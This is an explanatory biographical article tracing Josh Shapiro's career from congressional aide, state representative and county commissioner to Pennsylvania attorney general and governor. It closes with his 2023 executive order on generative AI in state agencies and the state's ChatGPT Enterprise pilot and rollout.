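# Josh Shapiro's career and how AI policy entered his governorship

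## How did Josh Shapiro rise from congressional aide to county chair?

Josh Shapiro is a Democratic lawyer and politician who has been governor of Pennsylvania since January 2023. *Josh Shapiro wins second term as Pennsylvania governor* (Couloumbis and White, 2026) describes his easy victory over the Republican Stacy Garrity on November 3, 2026. Governors matter to AI policy because they direct the state's agencies. A governor can use an executive order, a written instruction to those agencies, to decide how state employees use generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other content on request. An executive order cannot change a statute. New statutes, whether they concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or data centers (buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services and can use as much power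 as a town), need the approval of Pennsylvania's legislature, the General Assembly, which has a House of Representatives and a Senate. In Shapiro's first two years, Democrats held the House by 102 seats to 101, Republicans held the Senate, and little substantial legislation passed apart from the two annual budgets, according to WHYY's *Democrat elected speaker of tied Pennsylvania House after GOP candidate bows out*.

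### From Washington to the state House

Shapiro grew up in Montgomery County, in the Philadelphia suburbs, and earned a degree in political science from the University of Rochester in 1995. In April 1996 he began working in the public diplomacy department of the Israeli embassy in Washington, where he stayed about six months. A spokesperson later described the job as largely educating the public about Israel. That September he joined the staff of Representative Peter Deutsch. He then worked as a legislative assistant to Senator Carl Levin and as a senior adviser to Senator Robert Torricelli, for whom he planned foreign affairs trips, including one to North Korea. From 1999 to 2003 he was chief of staff to Representative Joe Hoeffel, whose district included parts of Montgomery County.

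Sources disagree slightly on the dates of Shapiro's early jobs. According to his official Pennsylvania House of Representatives biography, *Joshua D. Shapiro*, he was a congressional aide from 1994, a year before he graduated and two years before the job with Deutsch. The dates of his work for Hoeffel are more certain, and that work overlapped with his legal training. He studied at night and received his law degree from Georgetown University in 2002, according to Philadelphia magazine's *Is Josh Shapiro the Guy to Clean Up Kathleen Kane's Scandal-Ravaged Office?* (2016).

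Of all these jobs, the one with Hoeffel led most directly to elected office. Hoeffel had once represented the 153rd state House district, around Abington Township, and when he gave up the seat, a Republican, Jon Fox, won it. Fox later beat Hoeffel by 84 votes in a 1996 race for Congress but lost the rematch in 1998, and Shapiro became Hoeffel's chief of staff in 1999. In 2004, Ellen Bard, the Republican who then held the 153rd district, left it to run for Congress. Fox tried to win back his old seat, and Shapiro ran against him.

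Shapiro trailed in the early polls. He reportedly knocked on 10,000 doors, and he campaigned on school funding and access to health care. He won with 18,237 votes to Fox's 15,022, or 54.3% to 44.7%. Philadelphia magazine reported a 12-point margin, but the returns put it at 9.6. Fox had name recognition from Congress and the county board, but the district had been growing more Democratic since his time there. But Republicans held a 110-to-93 majority in the state House after the election, so Shapiro took office in January 2005 as a junior member of the minority.

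### The speaker deal of January 2007

Two years later he was deputy speaker. A scandal over legislators' pay had created the opening. In July 2005 the legislature voted itself a raise in the middle of the night, and voters remembered it even after the legislature repealed it. Twenty-two House incumbents lost in 2006 and another 28 retired, according to The New York Sun's *Pennsylvania Democrats Elect Republican as House Speaker*. Democrats won 102 seats to the Republicans' 101, though a recount in Chester County kept the last seat in doubt for weeks.

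With a one-seat majority, the Democrats needed every member's vote to elect a speaker. Their leader, Bill DeWeese, expected to take the post from the sitting Republican speaker, John Perzel. Over the New Year weekend, Thomas Caltagirone, a Berks County Democrat who had served for thirty years, wrote to colleagues that he would vote for Perzel. If every other member voted by party, his switch would turn a 102–101 win for DeWeese into a 102–101 win for Perzel.

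Shapiro responded by looking for a Republican whom Democrats could elect. On New Year's Eve he telephoned Dennis O'Brien, a moderate from Philadelphia, and offered to make him speaker, as The Forward's *Pa. Lawmaker Short-circuits GOP Grab* recounts. The rest took less than 48 hours, and Worden, Couloumbis and a colleague (2007) recorded much of it in the live blog *10 a.m., Jan. 3*. O'Brien hesitated at first because he was concerned about the people who had been loyal to him. On New Year's Day senior Democrats met him for three hours at a hotel in West Conshohocken, and Governor Ed Rendell joined by telephone. Talks resumed on the morning of January 2 at the governor's mansion, then moved to the office of Dwight Evans, a leading Philadelphia Democrat. The House convened shortly after noon, the members took their oaths, and DeWeese nominated O'Brien instead of himself.

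Most Democrats on the floor did not know this was coming. Peter Daley, a Democratic member from southwestern Pennsylvania, told Zalar in *Local Democrats support GOP speaker* that the party had dropped a planned caucus meeting that morning to keep its plan secret. Leaders sought votes on the floor while Perzel, trying to make his own case, promised to split control of the committees evenly between the parties. O'Brien won 105 to 97, with three Democrats voting for Perzel and six Republicans voting for O'Brien. One of the six, David Steil, said the prospect of reform had persuaded him because he doubted that the rule changes he wanted could pass without a speaker's support.

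Two weeks later, O'Brien described the terms in an interview for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Pa. House speaker vows nonpartisanship* (2007). He would not raise campaign money for candidates of either party, and in return the Democratic leaders would not try to replace him during the two-year session. Shapiro, whom O'Brien called "my new best friend," would fill the new post of deputy speaker and help him hear from ordinary members. Much remained vague, and O'Brien recalled asking Shapiro on the way to the floor how it was going to work. Daley described stricter terms, saying O'Brien could remain speaker as long as he kept to the Democratic agenda, and that other moderate Republicans might be interested in the job if he strayed.

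Accounts also differ on who deserves the credit. Zalar credited the plan to DeWeese, whose district lay in her newspaper's part of the state. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *O'Brien's speaker deal upset GOP* (2007) called it a "master stroke" by Shapiro, with DeWeese's support. Evans, who took part in the negotiations, said on the day of the vote that Shapiro had made the first approach, and O'Brien also said Shapiro had recruited him. So the idea was very probably Shapiro's, but it would have failed if DeWeese had not given up the job he wanted and brought nearly all of his caucus with him.

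The arrangement did change how the House worked. O'Brien created a Commission on Legislative Reform, co-chaired by Shapiro and Steil, who each chose 11 members from their own party. By June 2007 the House had ended late-night sessions and last-minute amendments and required members to post amendments in advance. The commission also proposed limits on campaign donations and wider access to government records. Both proposals needed legislation and had not yet become law.

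Newspapers had split over the deal at the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer's editorial *Pa. House Speaker* (2007) judged it the one backroom deal that the state capital had got right. The Butler Eagle's *House pols provide drama, talk of reform, and business as usual* welcomed the change of leadership but said the method recalled Harrisburg's taste for intrigue. Republican leaders felt betrayed. O'Brien was the only Republican to vote for Rendell's budget that June, and when a reporter asked the Republican leader, Sam Smith, whether O'Brien was now a man without a caucus, Smith said yes. The deal, which looked bipartisan from Shapiro's side, had given Democrats most of the benefits of controlling the chamber, and DeWeese became majority leader.

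The gain was large for Shapiro, who was 33 and in his second term in a legislature that normally promoted by seniority. Although he owed DeWeese for it, he publicly called on him to step down from the leadership in 2008, after a corruption scandal reached DeWeese, and described him as a "symbol of a broken system." Shapiro was also among the first public supporters of Barack Obama's presidential campaign in a state where most of the Democratic establishment backed Hillary Clinton.

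In 2007 and 2009 Shapiro introduced his best-known bills, three measures to divest state funds from companies doing business with Iran and, later, Sudan. Supporters made a moral case for divestment, modeled on the campaign against apartheid South Africa. An Iran bill cleared a House committee in July 2009, and early in 2010 Shapiro joined Senator Bob Casey in pressing for a federal law to let state pension funds divest from Iran. Later that year Pennsylvania enacted a law requiring its public pension funds to divest from companies active in Iran or Sudan.

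### Montgomery County, 2012 to 2016

Republicans won back the state House in 2010, putting Shapiro in the minority again. In 2011 he ran for the Montgomery County Board of Commissioners, which serves as both the county's legislature and its executive. Its three members set the property tax rate, adopt the budget and run the county's departments. In Montgomery County, the third most populous in the state, they were responsible for a jail, the 911 system, employee pensions and a share of the community college's funding. In practice, one seat goes to the minority party, so a party needs the other two to control the board.

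Republicans had never lost control of the board before 2011. The county had been growing less Republican for years, as Democratic voters moved in from Philadelphia and the national Republican Party moved to the right. Philadelphia magazine credits Shapiro and the county party chief, Marcel Groen, with leading the Democratic takeover. Shapiro resigned from the House on January 3, 2012, and became chair of the board the same day. He later described himself as the first Democrat to lead the county in 150 years.

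Shapiro inherited a budget problem that his predecessors had already begun to solve. In December 2011 the outgoing board, which included his old employer Hoeffel, raised county property taxes by 17%. The increase brought in an extra $26.2 million a year and raised the average homeowner's county bill from $453 to $530, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2011) reported. The board had first considered $14.6 million in spending cuts. Philadelphia magazine later praised Shapiro and his colleagues for closing a "yawning deficit" while raising employees' pay and pension contributions, but it did not mention the revenue from the earlier tax increase.

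Shapiro himself introduced two changes to how the county handled money. The first was zero-based budgeting, which requires each department to justify all its funding every year, instead of the usual practice of adding to last year's amount. The second moved pension investments from hedge funds, private funds that charge high fees for the chance of beating the market, to index funds, which track the market as a whole. Index funds give up the occasional windfall in exchange for lower costs and steadier returns.

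The board had a reputation for infighting before 2012, and even Shapiro's Republican colleague thought that Shapiro ended it. Bruce Castor, a former district attorney who held the minority seat until the start of 2016, said that he had never known a better county commissioner and praised Shapiro's skill at bringing people to agreement. His praise carries more weight because he had been a leading figure in the county's Republican Party. In 2016 Castor briefly ran the state attorney general's office after Kathleen Kane stepped down over a felony conviction, as WHYY's *Moving Pennsylvania's attorney general office past Kane could mean replacing Castor* reported.

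When Shapiro ran for attorney general in 2016, rivals in both the primary and the general election pointed to county contracts that went to companies shortly before or after their executives had donated to him, according to a later profile in The Forward. The timing raises a fair question about a politician who ran as a reformer, but it does not establish that a donation bought a contract.

Shapiro and his running mate, Val Arkoosh, kept the county board Democratic in the 2015 election. The Senate Democrats Harry Reid and Chuck Schumer also tried to recruit him to run against Senator Pat Toomey, but he turned them down. "I think you can get more done as attorney general," he told Philadelphia magazine. He won that office in November 2016. Arkoosh succeeded him as county chair on November 17, but he stayed on the board as vice chairman until January 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Montco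 proposes 11 percent property-tax hike* (2016) reported the handover, which explains why some lists end his chairmanship in 2016 and others in 2017.

That left him on the board for one last contentious vote, on a 2017 budget that raised the county's property tax by 11%, or about $66 a year on an average home worth $300,000. The increase did not affect school and township taxes, which the county does not set. It came from a new tax dedicated to the community college, which had been receiving $18 million from the general budget and would now get about $22 million from the new tax. The general tax rate stayed the same. Joseph Gale, the Republican who had replaced Castor, objected that this freed the old $18 million for other spending and amounted to "essentially a new tax." The budget did increase total spending, from $391 million to $409 million.

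Gale had described Shapiro that spring as reasonable and likable. At the December 15 vote, he told Shapiro he was "foaming at the mouth," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In heated session, Montco commissioners approve 11% tax hike* (2016). Gale outlined $7 million in cuts but declined to propose them in a formal motion after colleagues told him it was too late. Shapiro answered that keeping spending flat would mean cutting jobs, money for the college and pension payments. He and Arkoosh had the votes, and taxes rose for the second year in a row.

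The county's tax rate was still the lowest in the Philadelphia region, and the two Democrats said the new budget was smaller than the county's spending when they took over. But at the rates published at the time, the county tax bill on an average home was about $645 for 2017, up from $530 in the year Shapiro became chair. That increase of more than a fifth came on top of the 17% increase his predecessors had imposed.

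## What did he do as attorney general, and how did he win the governorship?

Shapiro left the county board on January 17, 2017, to become attorney general, the state's chief law officer. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. The office has a limited role in criminal law because local district attorneys prosecute most crimes. It handles corruption by state officials, large drug cases and cases that a district attorney hands over because of a conflict of interest. It has more freedom in civil law, where it can sue companies in the state's name. Shapiro's office relied heavily on the Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices in any trade.

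### The elections of 2016 and 2020

The attorney general's office was in disgrace when Shapiro ran for it. In August 2015 prosecutors charged the Democratic incumbent, Kathleen Kane, over leaks of secret grand jury material, allegedly meant to embarrass a political enemy. She dropped her reelection bid in February 2016 and resigned that August after a jury convicted her. Shapiro promised to restore the office's integrity and fight the opioid epidemic.

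The main objection to him was that he had never been a prosecutor. He had practiced corporate law at a Philadelphia firm since 2006 while holding elected office, and had chaired the Pennsylvania Commission on Crime and Delinquency since 2015. Both of his primary opponents were sitting district attorneys: Stephen Zappala of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and John Morganelli of Northampton County. A January poll that left Kane out showed Zappala at 20% and Shapiro at 19%, with about half of voters undecided. Shapiro had President Obama's endorsement, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, was among his largest donors. He won the April primary with 47% to Zappala's 37%.

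In November 2016 he beat John Rafferty, a Republican state senator, with 51.39% of the vote, on the day Donald Trump carried Pennsylvania. He won again in 2020 with 50.85%, against 46.33% for the Republican Heather Heidelbaugh. His share fell slightly because two minor-party candidates ran in 2020 and none had in 2016, but his lead over the Republican grew from 2.8 points to 4.5. His 3,461,472 votes were the most any candidate had received in Pennsylvania up to then, and slightly more than Joe Biden received on the same ballot.

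### Priests, opioids, wages and hospitals

Shapiro became nationally known for a case he inherited. The attorney general's office had long been investigating sexual abuse in the Catholic Church through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and can recommend charges and publish a report. Shapiro released the grand jury's report in August 2018. The jurors alleged that more than 300 priests had abused more than 1,000 children and that church leaders had covered it up. Most of the alleged crimes were too old to prosecute, so the report mainly worked through publicity and pressure on other officials. Josh Hawley, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, opened a similar investigation.

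The opioid settlement brought in far more money. In 2021 Shapiro helped negotiate a national agreement with the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson and three pharmaceutical distributors, which resolved thousands of lawsuits over their part in the epidemic. Pennsylvania's share was about $1 billion. The state was one of many parties, so he can claim only part of the credit.

Shapiro's office brought its own case against Glenn O. Hawbaker Inc., a construction company that had underpaid workers on public projects, where the law sets a minimum rate known as the prevailing wage. Under a plea agreement in August 2021, the company paid nearly $21 million to 1,267 workers, an average of roughly $16,500 each. The case was the largest criminal case over prevailing wages in American history.

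Shapiro intervened in a dispute between two health companies in western Pennsylvania. Highmark is a large insurer, and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) runs hospitals and sells competing insurance. In 2019, Highmark's customers were about to lose affordable access to many UPMC hospitals and doctors. Shapiro sued UPMC that February, arguing that it was failing in its duties as a charity, and in June the two companies agreed on a ten-year contract that preserved that access.

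In 2017 Shapiro announced the breakup of a "Million Dollar Heroin Ring" in Luzerne County, but all the charges collapsed after allegations that he had mishandled the sealing of wiretap recordings. He also prosecuted fellow Democrats. In 2019 he charged Movita Johnson-Harrell, a state representative, with perjury and with stealing from her own charity. She served two months in prison before moving to house arrest. In 2021 he charged another representative, Margo Davidson, over fraudulent expense claims, and she resigned and repaid the money.

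### Technology cases before 2023

As attorney general, Shapiro used general laws against technology companies years before his administration sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2026. Pennsylvania acted alone against Uber and, at first, against a publisher of gun files. It joined coalitions led by other states in the big antitrust suits.

The Uber case concerned a 2016 hack in which thieves took the names and driver's license numbers of at least 13,500 Uber drivers in Pennsylvania. Uber paid them to delete the data and keep quiet, and disclosed the breach only in November 2017. Dozens of states were already investigating when Shapiro filed his own suit in a Philadelphia court. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Shapiro Files Lawsuit against Uber for Massive Data Breach* (2018) announced the suit on March 5. His main claim was under the Breach of Personal Information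 Notification Act, which requires companies to tell people within a reasonable time that their data has been stolen. He had never used that law before. It allowed penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or as much as $13.5 million in this case. He also sued under the consumer protection law. Uber said it wanted to cooperate but disputed parts of his account, according to Scripps News' *Pennsylvania sues Uber over 2016 data breach*.

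Later that year the suit became part of a $148 million settlement between Uber and all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported in *Coalition of 51 Attorneys General Secure Reforms at Uber* that the state received $5.7 million, less than half of the theoretical maximum. Each affected driver in the state was due $100, and the other $4.35 million went to the office's consumer protection work. Uber also had to hire an outside assessor of its data security and carry out the assessor's recommendations.

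The dispute over 3D-printed guns moved much faster. Defense Distributed, a Texas organization run by Cody Wilson, wanted to publish computer files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic gun. The federal government had made it take such files down in 2013 but settled with it in July 2018, and Wilson planned a full release on August 1. On Sunday, July 29, Shapiro, Governor Tom Wolf and the state police went to federal court in Philadelphia. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Preliminary Injunction* (2018) argued that the files were a public nuisance because they would let people avoid the age limits and background checks in the state's Uniform Firearms Act. It also argued that the company was violating the consumer protection law by misleading Pennsylvanians into thinking it could legally sell such products there. Anticipating a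 free-speech defense, the plaintiffs argued that a buyer who downloads one of these files gets an actual gun, just as someone who downloads a song gets actual music.

At an emergency hearing the same evening, the company agreed to block users in Pennsylvania for the time being, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No 3-D gun plans in Pennsylvania, company agrees — for now* (2018), so no judge had to decide whether that comparison holds. Shapiro's office counted about 1,000 people nationwide who had already downloaded plans for an AR-15 rifle. Wilson promised to fight any permanent ban, saying, "Americans have the right to this data."

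Shapiro reached this agreement with the company, not with federal officials as some summaries of his career say, and he sued the federal government the next day. With eight other attorneys general, he argued that the U.S. State Department had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, when it reversed its position on the files. A federal judge in Washington State issued a temporary order within a day and a nationwide preliminary injunction on August 27, according to *Attorney General Shapiro and State AGs Win Nationwide Preliminary Injunction* (2018) from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

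The courts kept the federal restrictions in place only temporarily. In January 2020, the State Department issued a formal rule removing the guns and their files from its list of controlled weapons. That March, a judge blocked the part about the files, but an appeals court threw out that order in April 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021).

In March 2018, after news that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users, Shapiro and other state attorneys general wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, with questions about privacy. It is safer to describe Shapiro as a joint leader of the group, since sources differ on who led it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Bipartisan Group of 41 State Attorneys General Ask Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg* credited Shapiro, while the Hartford Business Journal reported that Connecticut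 was leading with Shapiro and three others.

His office also said it led the national investigation of Equifax, a credit bureau whose 2017 breach exposed the data of nearly 148 million Americans, at least 5.5 million of them in Pennsylvania. Equifax settled with 50 attorneys general for $600 million, including up to $425 million for consumers, according to *AG Shapiro Secures $600 Million from Equifax in Largest Data Breach Settlement* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2019).

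In December 2020 Pennsylvania joined two antitrust suits within nine days. In the suit against Facebook, led by New York, the states alleged that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly by cutting off rival apps from its platform, in violation of Section 2 of the Sherman Act. They also challenged its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that harm competition. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office summed up the alleged strategy as "buy or bury" in *AG Shapiro Files Lawsuit Seeking to End Facebook’s Illegal Monopoly* (2020). A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2021, largely because the states had waited so long to challenge the two purchases.

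The Google suit also relied on Section 2 of the Sherman Act and challenged contracts that, the states argued, kept rival search engines from reaching users. An executive committee of eight other states ran the investigation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Josh Shapiro Files Lawsuit Seeking to End Google’s Illegal Monopoly* (2020). The case ran alongside one from the U.S. Justice Department and ended better for the plaintiffs. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly.

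Pennsylvania had a larger part in a privacy case against Google, though Oregon and Nebraska led the negotiations. Google's Location History setting was off unless a user turned it on, but a second setting, Web & App Activity, also collected location data and was on by default. The states concluded that this misled users and violated state consumer protection laws. *Attorney General Josh Shapiro Announces $391 Million Settlement with Google* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2022) reports that Pennsylvania's share was $19.67 million and that the state sat on the executive committee. Google also agreed to give users more information about location tracking and to limit some uses of the data. Shapiro announced the deal on November 14, 2022, six days after winning the governorship.

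### Pardons and the fight with Larry Krasner

Much of the criticism of Shapiro as attorney general came from his own party's left. The attorney general has one of five seats on the Board of Pardons, which advises the governor on whether to forgive crimes or shorten sentences. In 2019 Shapiro voted against 24 of 41 applicants. He voted to shorten sentences fewer times than any other member and was one of only two members who opposed more applications than they supported. A single member could block an application from a prisoner serving life, because the governor can act on it only with the board's unanimous support.

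Shapiro's longest conflict was with Larry Krasner, a former defense lawyer who became Philadelphia's district attorney in 2018 and wanted fewer people in prison. The conflict was partly personal. Krasner joked that prosecutors who left his office for Shapiro's were "war criminals" who had fled to Paraguay, an allusion to Nazis escaping after the Second World War. Shapiro called the jokes "hateful."

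The more serious dispute was over a bill the General Assembly passed that gave the attorney general authority to prosecute illegal gun possession and sales in Philadelphia, work that belonged to Krasner's office. Krasner's supporters saw it as an attack on the city's right to govern itself. Some Democrats who had voted for the bill complained that they had not fully known what was in it. Two who had voted against it, Chris Rabb and Mary Jo Daley, said Shapiro had privately lobbied for it. Protesters began appearing at his public events.

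The two offices also had to work together. Krasner had once been the defense lawyer for Jeffrey Dennis, whom a Philadelphia police officer had shot dead in his car, so Krasner handed the case to Shapiro in August 2018. Shapiro announced in December that he would not charge the officers, explaining that breaking police procedure is not always a crime. Dennis's family then sued the officer and the city.

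### The 2022 campaign

Shapiro entered the race for governor on October 13, 2021. Wolf, who could not run again because of term limits, had already endorsed him. Progressives objected to Shapiro's feud with Krasner, his support for the death penalty and his compromises with police unions on reform bills, but they failed to find a challenger. By January 2022 he had $13.4 million, and in May he won the Democratic primary unopposed.

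That left him free to spend money on the Republican primary. His campaign ran a statewide television ad about Doug Mastriano, a Republican state senator who wanted to outlaw abortion and had tried to audit the 2020 presidential election. The narrator warned that a Mastriano victory would be "a win for what Donald Trump stands for." Democrats would hear that as an attack, but it recommended Mastriano to many Republican primary voters. Critics accused Shapiro of helping the opponent he thought he could beat most easily.

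Mastriano won the primary with 44% of the vote. Lou Barletta, a former congressman who finished second, said the advertising had probably helped Mastriano. But Mastriano was already ahead when it began, had Trump's endorsement, and beat Barletta by more than 20 points. The advertisement may have enlarged his lead, but it probably did not decide the primary. The tactic was still risky because it gave free publicity to a man who might have become governor.

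Shapiro's platform was hard to place in one wing of his party. He promised to protect voting and abortion rights and to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. He also wanted to hire 2,000 more police officers and cut the corporate tax rate from nearly 10% to 4% by 2025. He opposed mask and vaccine mandates, and he was skeptical of joining a regional program to make power plants pay for their carbon emissions. He supported scholarships that families in failing school districts could spend on private school tuition, an idea more common among Republicans. In and around the summer, fifteen former Republican officials endorsed him, including Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security.

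Shapiro changed his mind on the death penalty. In 2016 he had said that the state should reserve it for the most heinous crimes. Now he said he would sign a bill to abolish it and would sign no death warrants in the meantime. He told the Pennsylvania Capital-Star that cases he saw as attorney general had convinced him the system needed reform, and that he had never sought a death sentence in that office. The new position also addressed one of the progressives' main complaints, although he had no primary opponent pressuring him to change.

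On November 8, 2022, Shapiro beat Mastriano 56.5% to 41.7%, a margin of nearly 800,000 votes. It was the widest margin for a non-incumbent in a Pennsylvania governor's race since 1946. Mastriano had struggled to raise money and had largely avoided the press, so it is hard to tell how much of the margin came from Shapiro's appeal and how much from his opponent's weakness. Shapiro led by 31 points among independents in exit polls, and a sizable number of Trump's supporters also voted for him. He took office on January 17, 2023.

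## How did AI become part of his work as governor?

With Republicans in control of the state Senate, Shapiro did much of his early work through state agencies. On his first full day in office, he signed an executive order dropping the four-year degree requirement for 92% of state government jobs, about 65,000 positions. Two weeks later he issued Executive Order 2023-07, which required agencies to list every permit, license and certificate they issue and set a deadline for each. It led to PAyback, an online program that refunds the application fee when an agency misses its deadline.

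The repair of Interstate 95 gave Shapiro a reputation for speed. In June 2023 a tanker truck caught fire in Philadelphia and brought down part of the highway. His emergency declaration let the state skip its usual bidding rules, crews worked around the clock, and traffic was moving on a temporary roadway 12 days later.

Shapiro had a harder time with the General Assembly. In 2023 he backed a $100 million private-school voucher program that Senate Republicans wanted, then vetoed it to get the budget through the Democratic House, and the Republicans accused him of breaking a deal. The 2025 budget was more than four months late. Democrats did not win both chambers until November 2026 (Sweitzer, 2026, *Gov. Josh Shapiro lays out priorities with new mandate in Harrisburg*).

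The most serious criticism of Shapiro's conduct in office concerned Mike Vereb, his secretary of legislative affairs and a longtime ally. A former deputy accused Vereb of sexual harassment, and in September 2023 the state settled with her for $295,000. Vereb resigned later that month. Critics asked why Vereb had kept his job for months after she complained. Shapiro declined to discuss the case, citing confidentiality, and said his administration had a robust process for handling complaints. His office later said he did not learn of her complaint until months after she filed it. The settlement drew new attention in summer 2024, when Kamala Harris considered Shapiro as her running mate before choosing Tim Walz.

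### Executive Order 2023-19

Shapiro handled generative AI as he had handled permits and degree requirements, by giving instructions to state agencies. On September 20, 2023, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, he signed the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Executive Order 2023-19* (2023). It lists ten core values that agencies must weigh when they design, buy or use generative AI: privacy, accuracy, transparency, safety and security, equity and fairness, innovation, adaptability, proportionality, employee empowerment, and service to the agency's mission.

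Some of these values carry specific duties. For accuracy, agencies must confirm that a tool produces verifiable information. For equity and fairness, they must test for bias. For transparency, they must disclose the use of AI in services for the public, along with "what Bias testing was done, if any." The words "if any" weaken the duty to test, because they allow for an agency that has done no testing and only discloses that fact.

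The order also created the Generative AI Governing Board, which has twelve members and meets monthly. Five come from the governor's circle: his chief of staff, his general counsel, and his heads of digital strategy, policy, and transformation and opportunity. The secretary of administration chairs the board. The other members are the state's chief officers for information technology, information security, data and privacy, and the deputy secretaries for procurement and workforce development. Every seat belongs to an administration official or that official's designee, though PhillyVoice's *Gov. Shapiro creates AI governing board* (2023) described the members as senior officials and "experts in the field." Unions and outside experts can advise the board but have no vote.

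An agency that wants to use a generative AI tool submits its request to the board. The board reviews the tool for bias and security, checks the proposed use against the ten values, and makes a recommendation to the Office of Administration, which runs information technology and human resources for the agencies. The board can only recommend, and the Pennsylvania Code's *Generative AI Governing Board responsibilities* describes its duty the same way. The board must also encourage agencies to use generative AI where it would improve services.

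The order applies only to agencies under the governor's jurisdiction, not to the legislature, the courts or local governments, and it places no duties on AI companies. It covers only generative AI, so a program that scores benefit applications would mostly fall outside it. However, the Office of Administration must consider the ten values in its own policies on automated decisions. Nobody can sue the state for violating the order, and any governor can rescind it.

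Shapiro's stated reasons were mostly about keeping up with AI. Residents were already using AI tools and expected their government to understand them, he said in remarks published in Carnegie Mellon University's *Gov. Shapiro Visits CMU — Birthplace of AI — To Sign Executive Order*. "We don't want to let AI happen to us," he added. He contrasted his approach with that of states such as Maine, which had paused its agencies' use of generative AI for six months, according to the Pittsburgh public radio station WESA. He argued that a ban would deprive Pennsylvanians of better services, promised that AI would not replace state workers, and left schools and universities to write their own rules. His only comment on protecting consumers from AI-assisted fraud was that several agencies were working on it.

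Within a week, the Office of Administration issued its first policy on generative AI. By 2025, the policy barred employees from entering private data into AI tools or letting the tools make decisions for them, and required employees to check all output (Hakas, 2025, *More Pa. government agencies are turning to AI. Critics say that's risky*).

### The ChatGPT pilot

In January 2024, Pennsylvania became the first state to sign an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The state bought ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organizations that does not use customers' data to train models. During the formal pilot, from March 2024 to March 2025, 175 employees in 14 agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise. Licenses, training and support cost $108,000, or about $617 per participant.

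*Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2025) describes the state's methods. Staff invited everyone in the Office of Administration to volunteer and picked the first group by hand to get a range of jobs. They later added the remaining volunteers and people from other agencies. Participants filled in a survey every other week for about eight weeks and another at the end, and they could join weekly focus groups. In all, 136 participants gave feedback in 599 survey responses. Nearly half had never used ChatGPT before.

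Writing and drafting made up 36% of the uses participants reported, research and exploring ideas 27%, and summarizing 13%. One team used ChatGPT to help merge 93 information technology policies into 34. The original policies filled more than 500 pages, and every vendor had to follow them. A human resources employee built a custom version of ChatGPT to answer questions about 3,600 job descriptions. ChatGPT was bad at citing sources and extracting text from PDF files. One participant who used it for legal research found that it invented cases and that its legal answers were "almost never correct."

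About 85% of participants rated the experience positively, but many did not use the tool much. Participants had expected to use it for six kinds of task on average but reported using it for half as many. In the final survey, 48% said they used it occasionally with no particular purpose, and only 30% used it consistently for many tasks. Another 4% had stopped or never started. The state thought the true share was probably higher, because people who had given up may have ignored the surveys.

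The best-known result is that employees saved an estimated 95 minutes a day on days when they used ChatGPT. They used it for an average of 35 minutes on those days, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *Empowering Pennsylvania’s Workforce with Generative AI* (2025). Both figures are participants' own estimates from the final survey. The estimated saving in the first phase was 105 minutes.

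Public accounts soon dropped the qualifier that the saving applied only to days when participants used ChatGPT. The governor's press office announced "an average of 95 minutes per day," and StateScoop's *Pennsylvania expanded generative AI to 3,000 employees, with thousands more in training* reported a saving of about eight hours a week. Saving 95 minutes a day adds up to about eight hours over five working days, so the weekly figure holds only for someone who uses ChatGPT every working day, which many participants did not.

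Even for days when employees used the tool, the number is weak evidence of higher productivity. The state did not time anyone's work or compare participants with similar employees who lacked the tool. Participants had to guess how long a task would have taken without it, and it is unclear whether they subtracted the time they spent writing prompts and correcting errors. They were also volunteers, who were probably more enthusiastic about the tool than their colleagues, and the state warned that they did not represent its workforce. The surveys can show that many users found the tool worth having, and for which tasks, but not how much more work the agencies got done.

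Shapiro made a stronger claim when he presented the results at Carnegie Mellon in March 2025, saying the pilot had let his administration cut 30 days from the time it takes to bring on a new employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). Average hiring time did fall from 90 days to 58, but the Office of Administration attributed the drop to a broader effort to speed up hiring. ChatGPT helped with job postings, classifications and interview questions as part of that effort, but nobody measured its contribution separately.

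The pilot was more useful for finding problems early. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, said that an organization that discovers inaccuracies only after every employee has the tool may already have wrong information circulating (Nihill, 2026, *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout*).

### From 175 users to 3,000

Before expanding access, Shapiro made commitments to state workers. Steve Catanese, president of Local 668 of the Service Employees International Union, had worried that the pilot would lead to job losses and asked the state for protections. In a public letter dated March 21, 2025, Shapiro wrote that his administration would adopt AI to raise productivity, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI." He also set up a group in which union members and managers discuss how agencies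 use AI. A separate agreement with the union requires people to oversee the tools and review their output, and it defines a public employee as a person. Catanese said he knew of no other state that had agreed to AI protections in bargaining with a union, but he did not think they were guaranteed to last.

On September 11, 2025, Shapiro announced the wider rollout at the second AI Horizons Summit, a technology conference in Pittsburgh. "Any qualified employee" could now get ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot Chat, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Positions Pennsylvania as a National Leader in Responsible AI*. To qualify, employees had to take a course on responsible use. About 1,300 had finished it by then, and another 3,200 had enrolled.

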